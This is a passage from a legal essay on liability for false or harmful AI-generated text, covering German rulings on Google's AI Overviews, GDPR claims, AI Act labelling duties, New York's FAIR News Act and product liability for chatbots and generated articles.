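The reason about missing sources is the most persuasive, because a company can hardly claim to be storing someone else's information if no one else provided it. The reason about form covers more cases, and the judges applied it even where sources existed. Google submitted customer reviews that complained of some of the same practices, such as failing to unlock paid content, but the judges held that Google had adopted these complaints by reformulating them. On that reasoning, an accurate summary of a libellous article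 would also be the summariser's own statement. American courts have not settled that point.

The judges also gave machine-written opinions less protection than a person's. The accusation of dubious practices counted as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. But because an algorithm had produced it, the judges found that it did not express anyone's conviction and treated it mainly as part of Google's business. This reasoning could make it harder for an operator to defend its pipeline's commentary as free speech.

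### No fault for an injunction

Like the consumer association that sued Aesthetify, the publishers won an injunction without having to prove fault. Google may have to pay up to €250,000 for each breach, and the judges refused to limit the order to Germany. They rejected two of the publishers' requests, one because the overview did not contain the alleged statement, and the other because the publishers had not shown that a claim about working with a debt collector was false.

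Damages would require intent or negligence. For distress and other non-financial harm, German courts award money only if the violation is serious and no other remedy would make up for it. Even the fine for breaking an injunction requires fault, so a company that took every reasonable precaution might avoid paying if its model produced the same falsehood again. The judges held that changing the overview did not end the danger of repetition, since Google could not rule out that its algorithms would restore the old text.

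The judgment leaves open whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint. The judges said that this might be right, but they didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice. Grünecker, a law firm, thinks this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose content it is, because the judges did not limit the duty to obvious violations. For an operator like the news site, it is unclear whether a court would grant an injunction over an article before anyone had complained about it.

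### The Berlin judgment

Four days later, LG Berlin II described the same Google features as merely a new format for search results. A perfume company had complained that Google's AI listed cheaper imitations when users asked for "scent twins" of its brands. The company wanted an EU-wide ban, but the court found it could rule only on infringements in Germany, and it rejected the claim for those too.

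EU trade mark law prohibits using a mark in one's own commercial communication, and such use requires active conduct and control. The Berlin judges found that Google had neither steered the content of the summaries nor chosen sources to favour its advertisers. In their view, the AI's text depended only on which pages written by others matched the query. They also thought that a reasonably attentive user would recognise the text as a summary of search results and would not expect Google to write its own content. The claim under unfair competition law failed because a search engine and a perfume distributor do not compete.

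The results of the two cases are compatible. The Berlin summaries apparently reported what the linked websites contained, whereas the Munich overview invented connections between companies. The Berlin judges also did not have to consider the hosting exemption, and the perfume company had expressly said its case was not about whether Google failed to act after a warning. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* points out that the two cases raised different legal questions.

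The courts' reasoning conflicts in places. Both asked whether an average user would think Google had adopted the text as its own. The Munich judges thought such a user would take the overview as a finished answer, while the Berlin judges thought the links made its origin obvious. The Decoder doubts that Google lacks decisive influence, since it picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers look. Grünecker finds Berlin's approach more realistic and warns that holding search companies liable for every generated sentence could lead them to block too much.

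I think the Munich judges have the better argument where the AI has invented something, because the Berlin reasoning depends on the summary's content coming from third parties, and an invented claim doesn't come from them. The Berlin approach is stronger for accurate summaries, because the reader learns what someone else has published and the injured person can sue that publisher.

Neither judgment helps the news site's operator much. The site's articles don't appear above a list of search results, and a reader who sees a headline, a byline and a photograph has no reason to think of them as search results in a new format.

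### Frankfurt, Hamburg and Aachen

Frankfurt's regional court had considered AI Overviews earlier, on 10 September 2025, when plastic surgeons challenged a summary about penis enlargement. The judges dismissed the application because they found that the summary, read as a whole, was not false. But they thought it entirely possible that an incorrect overview could unlawfully obstruct competitors, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. This theory comes from antitrust law and depends on Google's dominance in search, so it would not work against a small news site.

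The Hamburg order against xAI followed less than two weeks later. It concerned Grok's false claim that Campact, a campaigning association, received taxpayers' money. X is ordinarily a host for what its users post, but Grok's posts came from a company under the same ownership. Article 6(2) of the DSA denies the hosting exemption when the user acts under the host's authority or control, so X might not have been able to claim it for Grok's posts even if xAI counted as a user.

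The case closest to the teacher's came before the regional court in Aachen. A doctor had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June 2026. On 28 August a colleague pointed out the results of searching for the doctor's name with the German word for being released from one's duties. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation, attributed to the doctor a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google that day, and Google replied that it would do nothing. A lawyer's letter in September did not help.

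On 24 September the Aachen judges issued an interim injunction against three versions of the text. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, explains that they followed the Munich court in holding Google responsible for its AI's answers, and also relied on Google's refusal to act after two warnings. The judges remarked that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have concluded that the statements were false. That is optimistic, because models often accept a user's objection whether or not it is true. The doctor's sworn statement and the judges' own knowledge that the criminal case had been against someone else were firmer grounds for finding the statements false.

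Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm decisions as converging. This overstates the agreement, since the surgeons lost in Frankfurt and he omits the Berlin ruling. But the decisions, like the earlier Kiel judgment on company notices, do agree that a company can be legally responsible for false statements by an AI it offers.

Higher courts have said little so far. Google said it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), but no appeal decision appears to have been issued by early December 2026. Because the publishers asked for interim relief, the appeal would end at Munich's higher regional court. The question could reach the Federal Court of Justice only through a full lawsuit. The Hamm case about Aesthetify's chatbot was a full lawsuit,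 but that chatbot answered for the company on its own website, so the Federal Court could decide an appeal without discussing summaries of other people's pages.

### Data-protection claims

People can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the Munich publishers could not because it protects only natural persons. A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. Article 5 requires the "controller", whoever decides how and why to process personal data, to keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The person concerned can demand correction or erasure under Articles 16 and 17.

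The Vienna privacy group noyb has used these provisions against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data-protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, only block it, which would also have blocked other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had generated a false story that he murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third, which included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI connected it to web search.

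An AI company can argue that accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, and that users understand a chatbot is meant to produce plausible text. The EU's data-protection authorities partly answered this argument in a May 2024 joint report on ChatGPT. They thought users were likely to take its answers as factually accurate, and that warnings about errors, though useful, were not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. The argument is even weaker for a news site, whose purpose is to tell readers what happened.

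Damages are also easier to claim under Article 82 than under ordinary German law. The EU Court of Justice has held that the claimant must prove an infringement and actual harm, but distress can count as harm even if it is not serious. The Court presumes that the controller was at fault, so the company must prove that it was not responsible for the event that caused the harm.

The Court went further on 2 December 2025 in *Russmedia* (C-492/23). An unknown person had posted an ad on a Romanian classifieds site falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, the site's owner, removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a second court reversed the award under the hosting exemption.

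The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a controller along with the advertiser, because it had published the advertisement for its own commercial purposes and its terms let it copy, change and pass on users' content. Russmedia therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication, check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent, and take measures against copying. The Court also held that the hosting exemption does not excuse breaches of the GDPR, and that these checks do not amount to general monitoring. The case arose under the old directive, but the same result should follow under the DSA, which also leaves the GDPR unaffected.

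Russmedia did not write the advertisement, so a company that writes and publishes its own articles should find it even harder to avoid being a controller. But the checks the Court required concern special categories of data, such as health, sex life and religion. A separate article also restricts the use of accusations of crime, and courts have yet to decide whether a site must check for them before publication.

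The main obstacle for a claimant is the exemption for journalism. The GDPR tells member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and German law, for instance, exempts journalistic work from most of the regulation, including the accuracy duty. The Court of Justice doesn't require a journalist to be a professional, but the processing must be solely for journalistic purposes. An operator could claim that its site exists solely to inform the public. A judge might reasonably answer that using software to match names and publishing the results unread is not journalism, but I know of no decision on this.

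### The teacher and the web host

Suppose the teacher lives in Germany. The operator cannot use Article 6, because it didn't store the article for anyone else. She can get an injunction without proving fault, and the operator would have to prove that the accusation was true, which it cannot do. To get money for the harm to her reputation, she has to show negligence and a serious violation, and a published accusation of theft against a named teacher should be serious enough. With a GDPR claim, she would not have to prove negligence, unless the operator can rely on the exemption for journalism.

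The operator may point out that its article agreed with its sources, unlike Google's overview in the Munich case. But neither source connected the teacher with the charge, and the Munich judges treated a similar link Google made between the publishers and the dubious companies as Google's own statement.

The developer can't rely on Article 6 for the published text either, because it generated the draft rather than storing it at a user's request. It needs a defence only if national law makes it responsible for the text.

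The web host can rely on Article 6, since it stores the site at the operator's request and knows nothing about the teacher. It gains that knowledge when she reports the page's address, explains the mistake and attaches the record with the other woman's date of birth, because a careful host can compare two dates without a detailed legal examination. If it then does nothing, it loses the exemption and may owe her damages under national law. A web host may be unable to block one page without blocking the whole site, so it will usually ask the operator to take the page down first.

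German law has a procedure for less obvious cases. In a 2011 decision about a blog, the Federal Court of Justice held that a host who receives a sufficiently specific complaint must normally forward it to the author. If the author doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the host must delete the post. If the author replies with good reasons, the host must ask the person who complained for evidence. This helps the teacher, because the host must delete the page if the operator doesn't answer its mail. It also helps the man whom the site accurately reported as charged with theft, because there may be nobody at the site to answer his complaint with the court record that proves the article right.

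## Human review and labelling under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, companies that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest in the EU have had to tell readers that an AI wrote it. Article 50(4) of the AI Act makes an exception if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Unlike the hosting exemption, this exception doesn't depend on who supplied the text. The AI Act doesn't require the operator of the news site to have its articles reviewed if it labels them as AI-written.

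The Act does not define human review. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain in detail what the Commission thinks human review requires. They do not bind the courts, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Who has to label what

The duty falls on the deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. In the Commission's view, having authority means taking responsibility for deciding to use the system and how to use it. The news company is therefore a deployer even though it rents its model. Its web host is not a deployer, because the host has no say in how the company uses AI. The person who ran the agent MJ Rathbun might also fall outside the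 duty if the project was a hobby.

A company outside the EU must comply if it foresees that its text will reach readers in the EU, for instance because it authorises distribution there. It does not have to comply if the text arrives through channels it could not foresee or control. An American site about American towns is a borderline case, because the Commission treats posting a deepfake on the open internet as distribution in the EU but does not mention text in that example.

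Article 50(2) separately requires the developer to mark its system's output in a form that software can detect. Developers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. This hidden mark does not replace the operator's label, which readers must be able to see without special tools.

Matters of public interest include politics, justice and law enforcement, public health and consumer safety, both local and national. The article about the teacher concerns a criminal charge and the one about fevers concerns health, so both are covered. In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper's website publishes an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The summary needs a label unless someone reviews it, even though a person wrote the article. Another example is a lifestyle article, partly altered by AI, about how diets affect a disease.

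The labelling duty covers short texts if they communicate facts. The Commission gives the example of a meteorological institute's social media post warning of a storm, and an alert about a shooting from an app like CrimeRadar seems similar. Police forces can leave the label off an unreviewed warning if the law authorises them to use AI in that way to fight crime, but a private app can't claim that exception. Fantasy novels and ordinary advertising copy fall outside the duty, although advertising that makes health or safety claims may be covered.

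### Whether a chatbot's answer is "published"

A text counts as published under Article 50(4) if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, at the same time or one after another. The Commission adapted this test from EU cases on broadcasting and copyright. A news summary that only the user who prompted the chatbot can see does not count as published.

A false answer about the teacher that reaches only one parent therefore needs no label, although it counts as published in a libel claim. The chatbot's provider must still make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

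Google's AI Overviews are harder to classify because Google generates them in response to individual searches. If Google stores one overview and shows it to everyone who types the same search, the text meets the Commission's test. If the software writes a new version each time, Google can argue that no two users read the same text, but that argument would be weak in a case like the one in Munich, where a second search some weeks later produced a similar accusation. Grok's posts on X are clearly published, because anyone can read them.

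### What counts as human review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible person, such as an editor-in-chief, actually uses their power to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance. Both must include fact-checking, and editorial control also includes checking that the sources are trustworthy.

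The Commission rejects several common substitutes:

- correcting spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy, without evidence that anyone applied it
- automated review, including review by a second AI system
- quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance

In one of its examples, an AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles, and a human editor then makes a superficial grammar check. The articles still need labels, as does a self-published AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed.

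Texts that qualify for the human-review exemption from labelling include an academic blog after internal peer review, a sustainability report checked by compliance staff, and a public safety warning approved by an official before release. An AI-assisted translation of a human-written article also qualifies if someone has reviewed the translation.

These examples leave some doubt about how expert a reviewer must be. An ordinary sub-editor could have caught the mistake in the fever article, but might not have the "relevant knowledge" that human review requires. The publisher could rely on editorial control instead, because the Commission's definition of it does not mention knowledge of the subject.

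It is also unclear whether an editor must approve every article. The better reading is that someone must check each one, because Article 50(4) exempts a text only if that text has undergone human review or editorial control. An operator publishing 2,000 articles a day might claim editorial control after checking a sample of 20, since editors-in-chief of large newspapers do not read everything they publish, but the other 1,980 would still need labels under the better reading.

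The human review exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved an article. A pipeline that automatically rewrites approved stories for search engines would need to label the new versions or send them back for review.

The exception does not require the article to be accurate. A reviewer might find the teacher's name in the court record, confirm her job on the school's website and approve the article without thinking to compare dates of birth. If a regulator accepted these checks as genuine fact-checking, the false article would not need a label.

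### Editorial responsibility

The second condition is that a person or company holds ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The Commission says the responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find, although they can be in a website's terms and conditions. A label can't appear only there, because readers must see it by the time they first encounter the text.

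The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility slightly differently, as effective control over the selection and organisation of content, whether or not national law imposes liability. An operator that chooses its site's sources and subjects may already have that control, even if nobody reads the articles. The Commission wants the two definitions interpreted consistently but treats them as separate concepts.

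Accepting editorial responsibility probably adds little to an operator's liability. The German courts in Kiel and Hamm held companies responsible for automated text without asking whether they had accepted responsibility for it. But a publisher relying on the exception should give the public a name and an address, which would help the teacher find someone to sue. That is a disadvantage for an operator that wants to stay anonymous, like the one behind North London News.

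### The code of practice, the regulators and the fines

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how developers can mark AI output and how deployers can label it. Deployers can also use the code to show that their review process meets the Act's standard. The Commission thinks this will be especially useful to companies that are not media organisations. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, the Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, have recognised the code as an appropriate way to show compliance.

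A company that signs the code can expect regulators to focus on whether it follows the code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and may get more requests for information. Regulators can also reduce a fine for a company that has followed the code. If a signatory opts out of a section, it loses these advantages for the duties that section covers.

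National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The EU's AI Office handles labelling only when the same company provides the model, builds the system and publishes the text, as xAI does with Grok. Regulators can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If the news site's operator had a turnover of €2 million, it would face a fine of at most €60,000. Texts published before 2 August 2026 do not need labels, but texts generated before that date and published after it do. The Commission calls its guidelines a first interpretation and plans to revise them as regulators gain experience and the Court of Justice decides cases.

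### A label or a reviewer

Article 50(4) seems to give publishers only a weak incentive to review AI-generated text. A publisher that checks its text can omit a label that might deter readers, but an operator that skips review only has to add the label once, as a line in its page template.

Review is far more expensive. Spending ten minutes on each of the site's 2,000 daily articles would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. At €20 an hour, that is roughly €2.4 million a year, more than the turnover in the example above. Even the maximum fine for breaking the rule would cost the company much less than reviewing every article.

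The exception is more useful to a newspaper that already has editors. It can use AI to draft or translate articles without labelling them, as long as its editors keep checking the substance. If it dismissed the editors, it would have to start labelling. The rule may therefore help preserve some existing review, but it gives a company set up to operate without reviewers little reason to hire any.

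An operator can choose between human review and labelling for each article. If 40 of the 2,000 articles accuse a named person of wrongdoing or give medical advice, one person could review those in under seven hours and the software could label the rest. This would be sensible, but the AI Act does not encourage it, because a label is enough for any article, including one that accuses someone of theft.

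Labels would probably have the most effect on sites that deceive their readers. A site like the South Florida Standard, which published under the names of invented reporters, would be much less convincing if every article began with a statement that AI wrote it. But the operators of such sites are also the least likely to comply, and a regulator has to identify them before it can fine them.

Readers also can't tell from a label whether anyone checked the article, since cautious publishers may label reviewed text as well. A missing label may be more useful to the person harmed. If the article about the teacher had no label, the operator would have to say that someone had checked the facts or admit that it had broken the rule. The teacher could then ask who checked the facts and what they compared them with.

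### Labelled text can still be unlawful

Complying with Article 50 does not make a false accusation lawful. Recital 137 of the Act states that meeting the transparency duties does not indicate that an AI system's output complies with other EU or national law. The Commission makes the same point about deepfakes, such as sexual images made without the subject's consent.

The operator might still argue that a label works like the warnings that helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's claim. But OpenAI warned users that its output could be wrong, while Article 50(4) only requires the operator to disclose that AI wrote the article. An explicit warning might help the operator in Germany, since the Munich judges counted the lack of one against Google.

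The Act gives the teacher no right to damages. She can complain to a regulator, but she would not receive any of the fine. To get money for the harm to her reputation, she would have to bring a claim under national defamation law or the GDPR.

Some countries, including Germany under section 823(2) of its Civil Code, let people claim damages for the breach of a law intended to protect them. The teacher would have difficulty using this provision, because the labelling duty is meant to protect readers from deception and she is the subject of the article. The missing label also did little to cause the harm, since her neighbours would have read the same accusation if the article had been labelled.

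The parent who followed the fever article has a somewhat better argument, because the parent was a reader and might have checked the dose if the article had been labelled as written by software. A court would have to accept that the rule protects readers' health and that a label would have changed what the parent did. The second point would be hard to prove.

Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of EU laws that consumer associations can enforce through collective lawsuits. An association like the one that sued Aesthetify could ask a court to make the news site label its articles. This would not help the teacher, who is not complaining as a consumer.

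### New York's proposal to require review

New York legislators considered making human review compulsory. The state's FAIR News Act has advanced further than any other state bill on AI in news media, according to Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). The original Senate bill, introduced in July 2025, would have required publishers to label AI-generated news. A human worker with authority to approve, reject or change it would also have had to review it before publication. But the bill did not mention fact-checking or knowledge of the subject, so a quick glance by an employee with the right authority might have been enough.

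The legislature removed the review requirement, along with job protections for journalists. American courts often treat breaking a protective statute as negligence, or as evidence of it, so people harmed by unreviewed articles could have cited the missing review in their claims. The requirement would have helped less in New York itself, where since 2020 even private people suing over statements on matters of public interest have had to prove actual malice.

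The final version is the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025). It requires a label at the top of news content that generative AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created", unless the content is eligible for copyright registration. It passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

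The copyright exemption produces results similar to the EU's, but for a different reason. American copyright requires a human author, so an article published straight from the model needs a label, while one that a journalist has substantially rewritten probably does not. The exemption depends on who wrote the article, not on whether anyone checked it. An editor could therefore rewrite the fever article for style, leave the wrong dose in place and publish it without a label, but would have to add one after checking every fact and changing nothing. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* predicts that the law may have little practical effect, because nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible for copyright.

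Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. A court could order the publisher to comply and impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill doesn't say whether every unlabelled article is a separate offence. If it is, publishing 2,000 unlabelled articles in a day could cost the news site almost $10 million, far more than a small company would risk in the EU.

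Supporters include journalists' unions. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, told Ethics and Journalism that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that the state would be forcing news organisations to publish its preferred message. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor, thinks the word "substantially" is too vague for a newsroom to apply. The broadcasters add that a station could be liable for an accurate story, or for an outside agency's report that it didn't know was AI-generated. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) warns that the smallest outlets would suffer most.

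The constitutional objection is serious. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A one-line label takes up much less space than a reply, but the state is still making the newspaper print it. Requiring a person to approve every article would interfere more directly with how editors work.

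On 4 November 2026 the FAIR News Act was one of 388 bills awaiting a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). She has until 31 December to decide. Later in November she vetoed a different bill, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. Its sponsors had introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and other state lawmakers, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Hochul said the bill might be unconstitutional because it covered all generative AI, including artistic work. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but it applies to the press, which has especially strong First Amendment protection.

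Another New York Senate bill, S9542, comes closer to requiring human review. According to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08451*, S9542 would prohibit publishing a newspaper, magazine or periodical that AI had wholly or partly produced "without significant human oversight". It would not let publishers use a label instead.

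## Product liability for harmful text

Product liability law exists to compensate physical injuries like that of the child who took three times the right dose of fever medicine. If the article, or the software that wrote it, were a defective product, the family could claim without proving that anyone at the news site had been careless. But American courts have long refused to treat published information as a product, and the EU Court of Justice took the same view in 2021. People who say chatbots harmed them now argue that generated text is different because a company designed the system that produces it.

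### A book and the ideas in it

In EU law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, while others ask what ordinary consumers would expect. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, mostly limits products to tangible goods sold commercially. It also counts things like electricity as products if people distribute and use them similarly enough to tangible goods.

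The leading American case on books is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be.

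The judges thought strict liability would do much more damage if it applied to words as well as goods, because people would hesitate to write about anything that might lead to an injury. They preferred to accept that "words and ideas have wings we cannot clip". The opinion lists similar rulings on a nursing textbook, whose remedy for constipation injured a student, and on a diet book whose reader died.

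The mushroom hunters had suggested a narrower rule, limited to books that teach a dangerous physical activity. The judges replied that they could not separate books on how to exercise properly from books on how to live a good life. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because a court could impose strict liability for publishing wrong medicine doses without threatening self-help books.

Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the Ninth Circuit did not disagree. It compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be like a compass. That remark is useful to people suing AI companies, although the judges in 1991 were probably not thinking of software that writes articles.

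The negligence claim failed too. The judges held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books, and they refused to make Putnam print a warning that it hadn't checked. A publisher can take on such a duty voluntarily. In an earlier California case, the court held that the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* could be held liable over a defective product because it had given the product the magazine's seal.

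The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) concerned a mistake much like the one in the fever article. On 31 December 2016, the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a column of free herbal medicine advice by a member of a religious order. It recommended treating rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused her severe pain.

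The Court treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as the medium that carried it. Because the advice was unrelated to the presentation or use of the newspaper, it could not make the newspaper defective. The publisher, the printer and the author were therefore not strictly liable. The reader could still bring a claim on another basis, such as fault.

Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, reads the ruling as applying to all printed media. A newspaper whose ink caused a rash could still be a defective product. He also thinks it makes no difference whether the publisher had editorial control over the text. If he is right, the publisher is not strictly liable for the column, whether an expert reviewed it before printing or nobody did.

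### Whether generated text is different

A person wrote the horseradish advice, but the fever article came from a process that engineers designed, and the same design can repeat the mistake in other articles. The family can therefore criticise the system instead of the words. For example, the software did not check the dose in the draft against the leaflet, and it posted medical advice before anyone had read it.

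Claims about design have made the most progress against chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with fictional characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. Federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead on 21 May 2025.

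Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on a Florida ruling in which a man hit by a Lyft driver said that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The alleged defects in Character.AI included its failure to check users' ages, its characters' human mannerisms, and the lack of any way to report problems or block indecent content. Conway accepted that the conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged defects.

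This reasoning could erase the distinction it depends on, because some change in design would have prevented almost any harmful sentence, including the wrong dose. The complaints about age checks and reporting tools are stronger because they don't depend on what a particular message said. The reader of a news article could make a similar complaint about a site with no working address for corrections, but a working address would not have helped the child, who took the medicine before anyone had reason to report the article.

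At that stage, Conway also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media posts without explaining why words strung together by a model express anything. She quoted Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether a platform's owners make any expressive choice if they let a language model decide which posts are hateful. The same question applies to an operator that never reads its articles. If the articles are not protected speech, the main reason for the result in *Winter* no longer applies. But a news site that chooses its subjects and publishes for the public has a much better claim to press freedom than a companion app.

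The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeal court will review the ruling. Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that early wins of this kind may give claimants false hope. Conway only had to decide whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and no jury considered whether the app was defective.

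*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar issues. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it at length with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, arguing among other things that OpenAI had designed the chatbot to encourage emotional dependence and had not made it end conversations about suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says Adam broke its terms of use and got around its safeguards.

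*Raine* does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that helped to bring the case, has since filed many more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California has combined many of the group's suits into a single coordinated proceeding. A ruling there on whether ChatGPT is a product could influence courts elsewhere, but the allegations concern a system that remembers users and adapts to them over months, whereas the fever article was the same for every reader and involved no further contact with them.

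Two other lawsuits are closer to the fever article because they involve medical advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says the chatbot's inaccurate advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Both claimants can argue that ChatGPT advised an individual about their own condition, as a doctor would, whereas a general article about fevers looks more like the horseradish column.

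Eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 also cite dangerous medical advice as an example, according to Bernard and Hendrix, but they mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. That allegation doesn't depend on whether text is a product, and a similar one could be made against a news site that advertised its unreviewed health articles as checked by doctors.

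In the largest design case to reach a jury so far, a Los Angeles jury decided in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube should pay $6 million, half of it punitive damages, to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, told the jurors not to consider the content of other people's posts, so the verdict rested on features such as endless scrolling. The verdict was for negligence and failure to warn. Kuhl had rejected the strict product liability claims in 2023. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes preparations for another round of trials.

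The verdict is of little help to the family in the fever case. A jury can find endless scrolling harmful regardless of what the posts say, but the injury in the fever case came from the wrong dose in the article. The verdict might help someone harmed by the way a crime app sends alerts, such as a child woken every night by alarming notifications.

### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continue to apply to those placed before that date. The literal wording of these provisions leaves out products placed on the market on 9 December itself, although the directive's introductory text suggests that the new rules should apply to them.

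The directive requires all member states to change their own laws by 9 December. Germany's government approved a draft of a new Product Liability Act in December 2025, meant to take effect on the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the government may owe compensation.

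The old rules will matter for years, because a model released in November 2026 remains under them unless its developer later modifies it substantially, for instance with an update that creates a new hazard. The 1985 definition of a product, quoted in the judgment in *VI v KRONE* (2021), covers movable goods and electricity but does not mention software. Mantrov concludes that a computer program on its own is not a product under those rules, though other lawyers disagree.

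#### Software is a product, but information is not

The new directive settles that dispute by listing software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Recital 13, in its introductory text, names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. The same recital states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product" and gives media files and e-books as examples of content the rules should not cover.

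The fever article is therefore almost certainly not a product, but the pipeline that wrote it may be. Article 4 counts a person who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and the rules can cover an unsold product once a business starts using it, so the operator could be the manufacturer of its own pipeline. Anyone injured by a defective product has a right to compensation, so the family need not have bought or used the software.

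The harder question is whether a defect in the pipeline caused the injury if the parent encountered only the article. The family could cite recital 32, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. They could also argue that the exclusion of information appears only in a recital, which can guide the interpretation of the directive's articles but can't override them.

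The operator would reply that the exclusion means little if a claimant can avoid it by suing over the software that wrote the information. Lawmakers had AI systems in mind when they drafted the directive, yet made no exception for generated text. Mantrov, writing about the Commission's original proposal, expected the result in Krone to stay the same for printed and electronic newspapers.

The operator has the better argument when the text is an article that anyone can read. The family's argument would be stronger if the site had offered a calculator that took a child's weight and returned a dose. The calculator's purpose would be to produce the right dose, so a wrong one would be a failure of the software. Recital 17 supports this kind of distinction by treating the traffic data supplied to a navigation system as a component of the product, because the system needs the data to work.

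#### Damage and the companies that pay

Article 6 covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The article excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. Claimants can recover financial losses that result from the damage it covers, and compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it.

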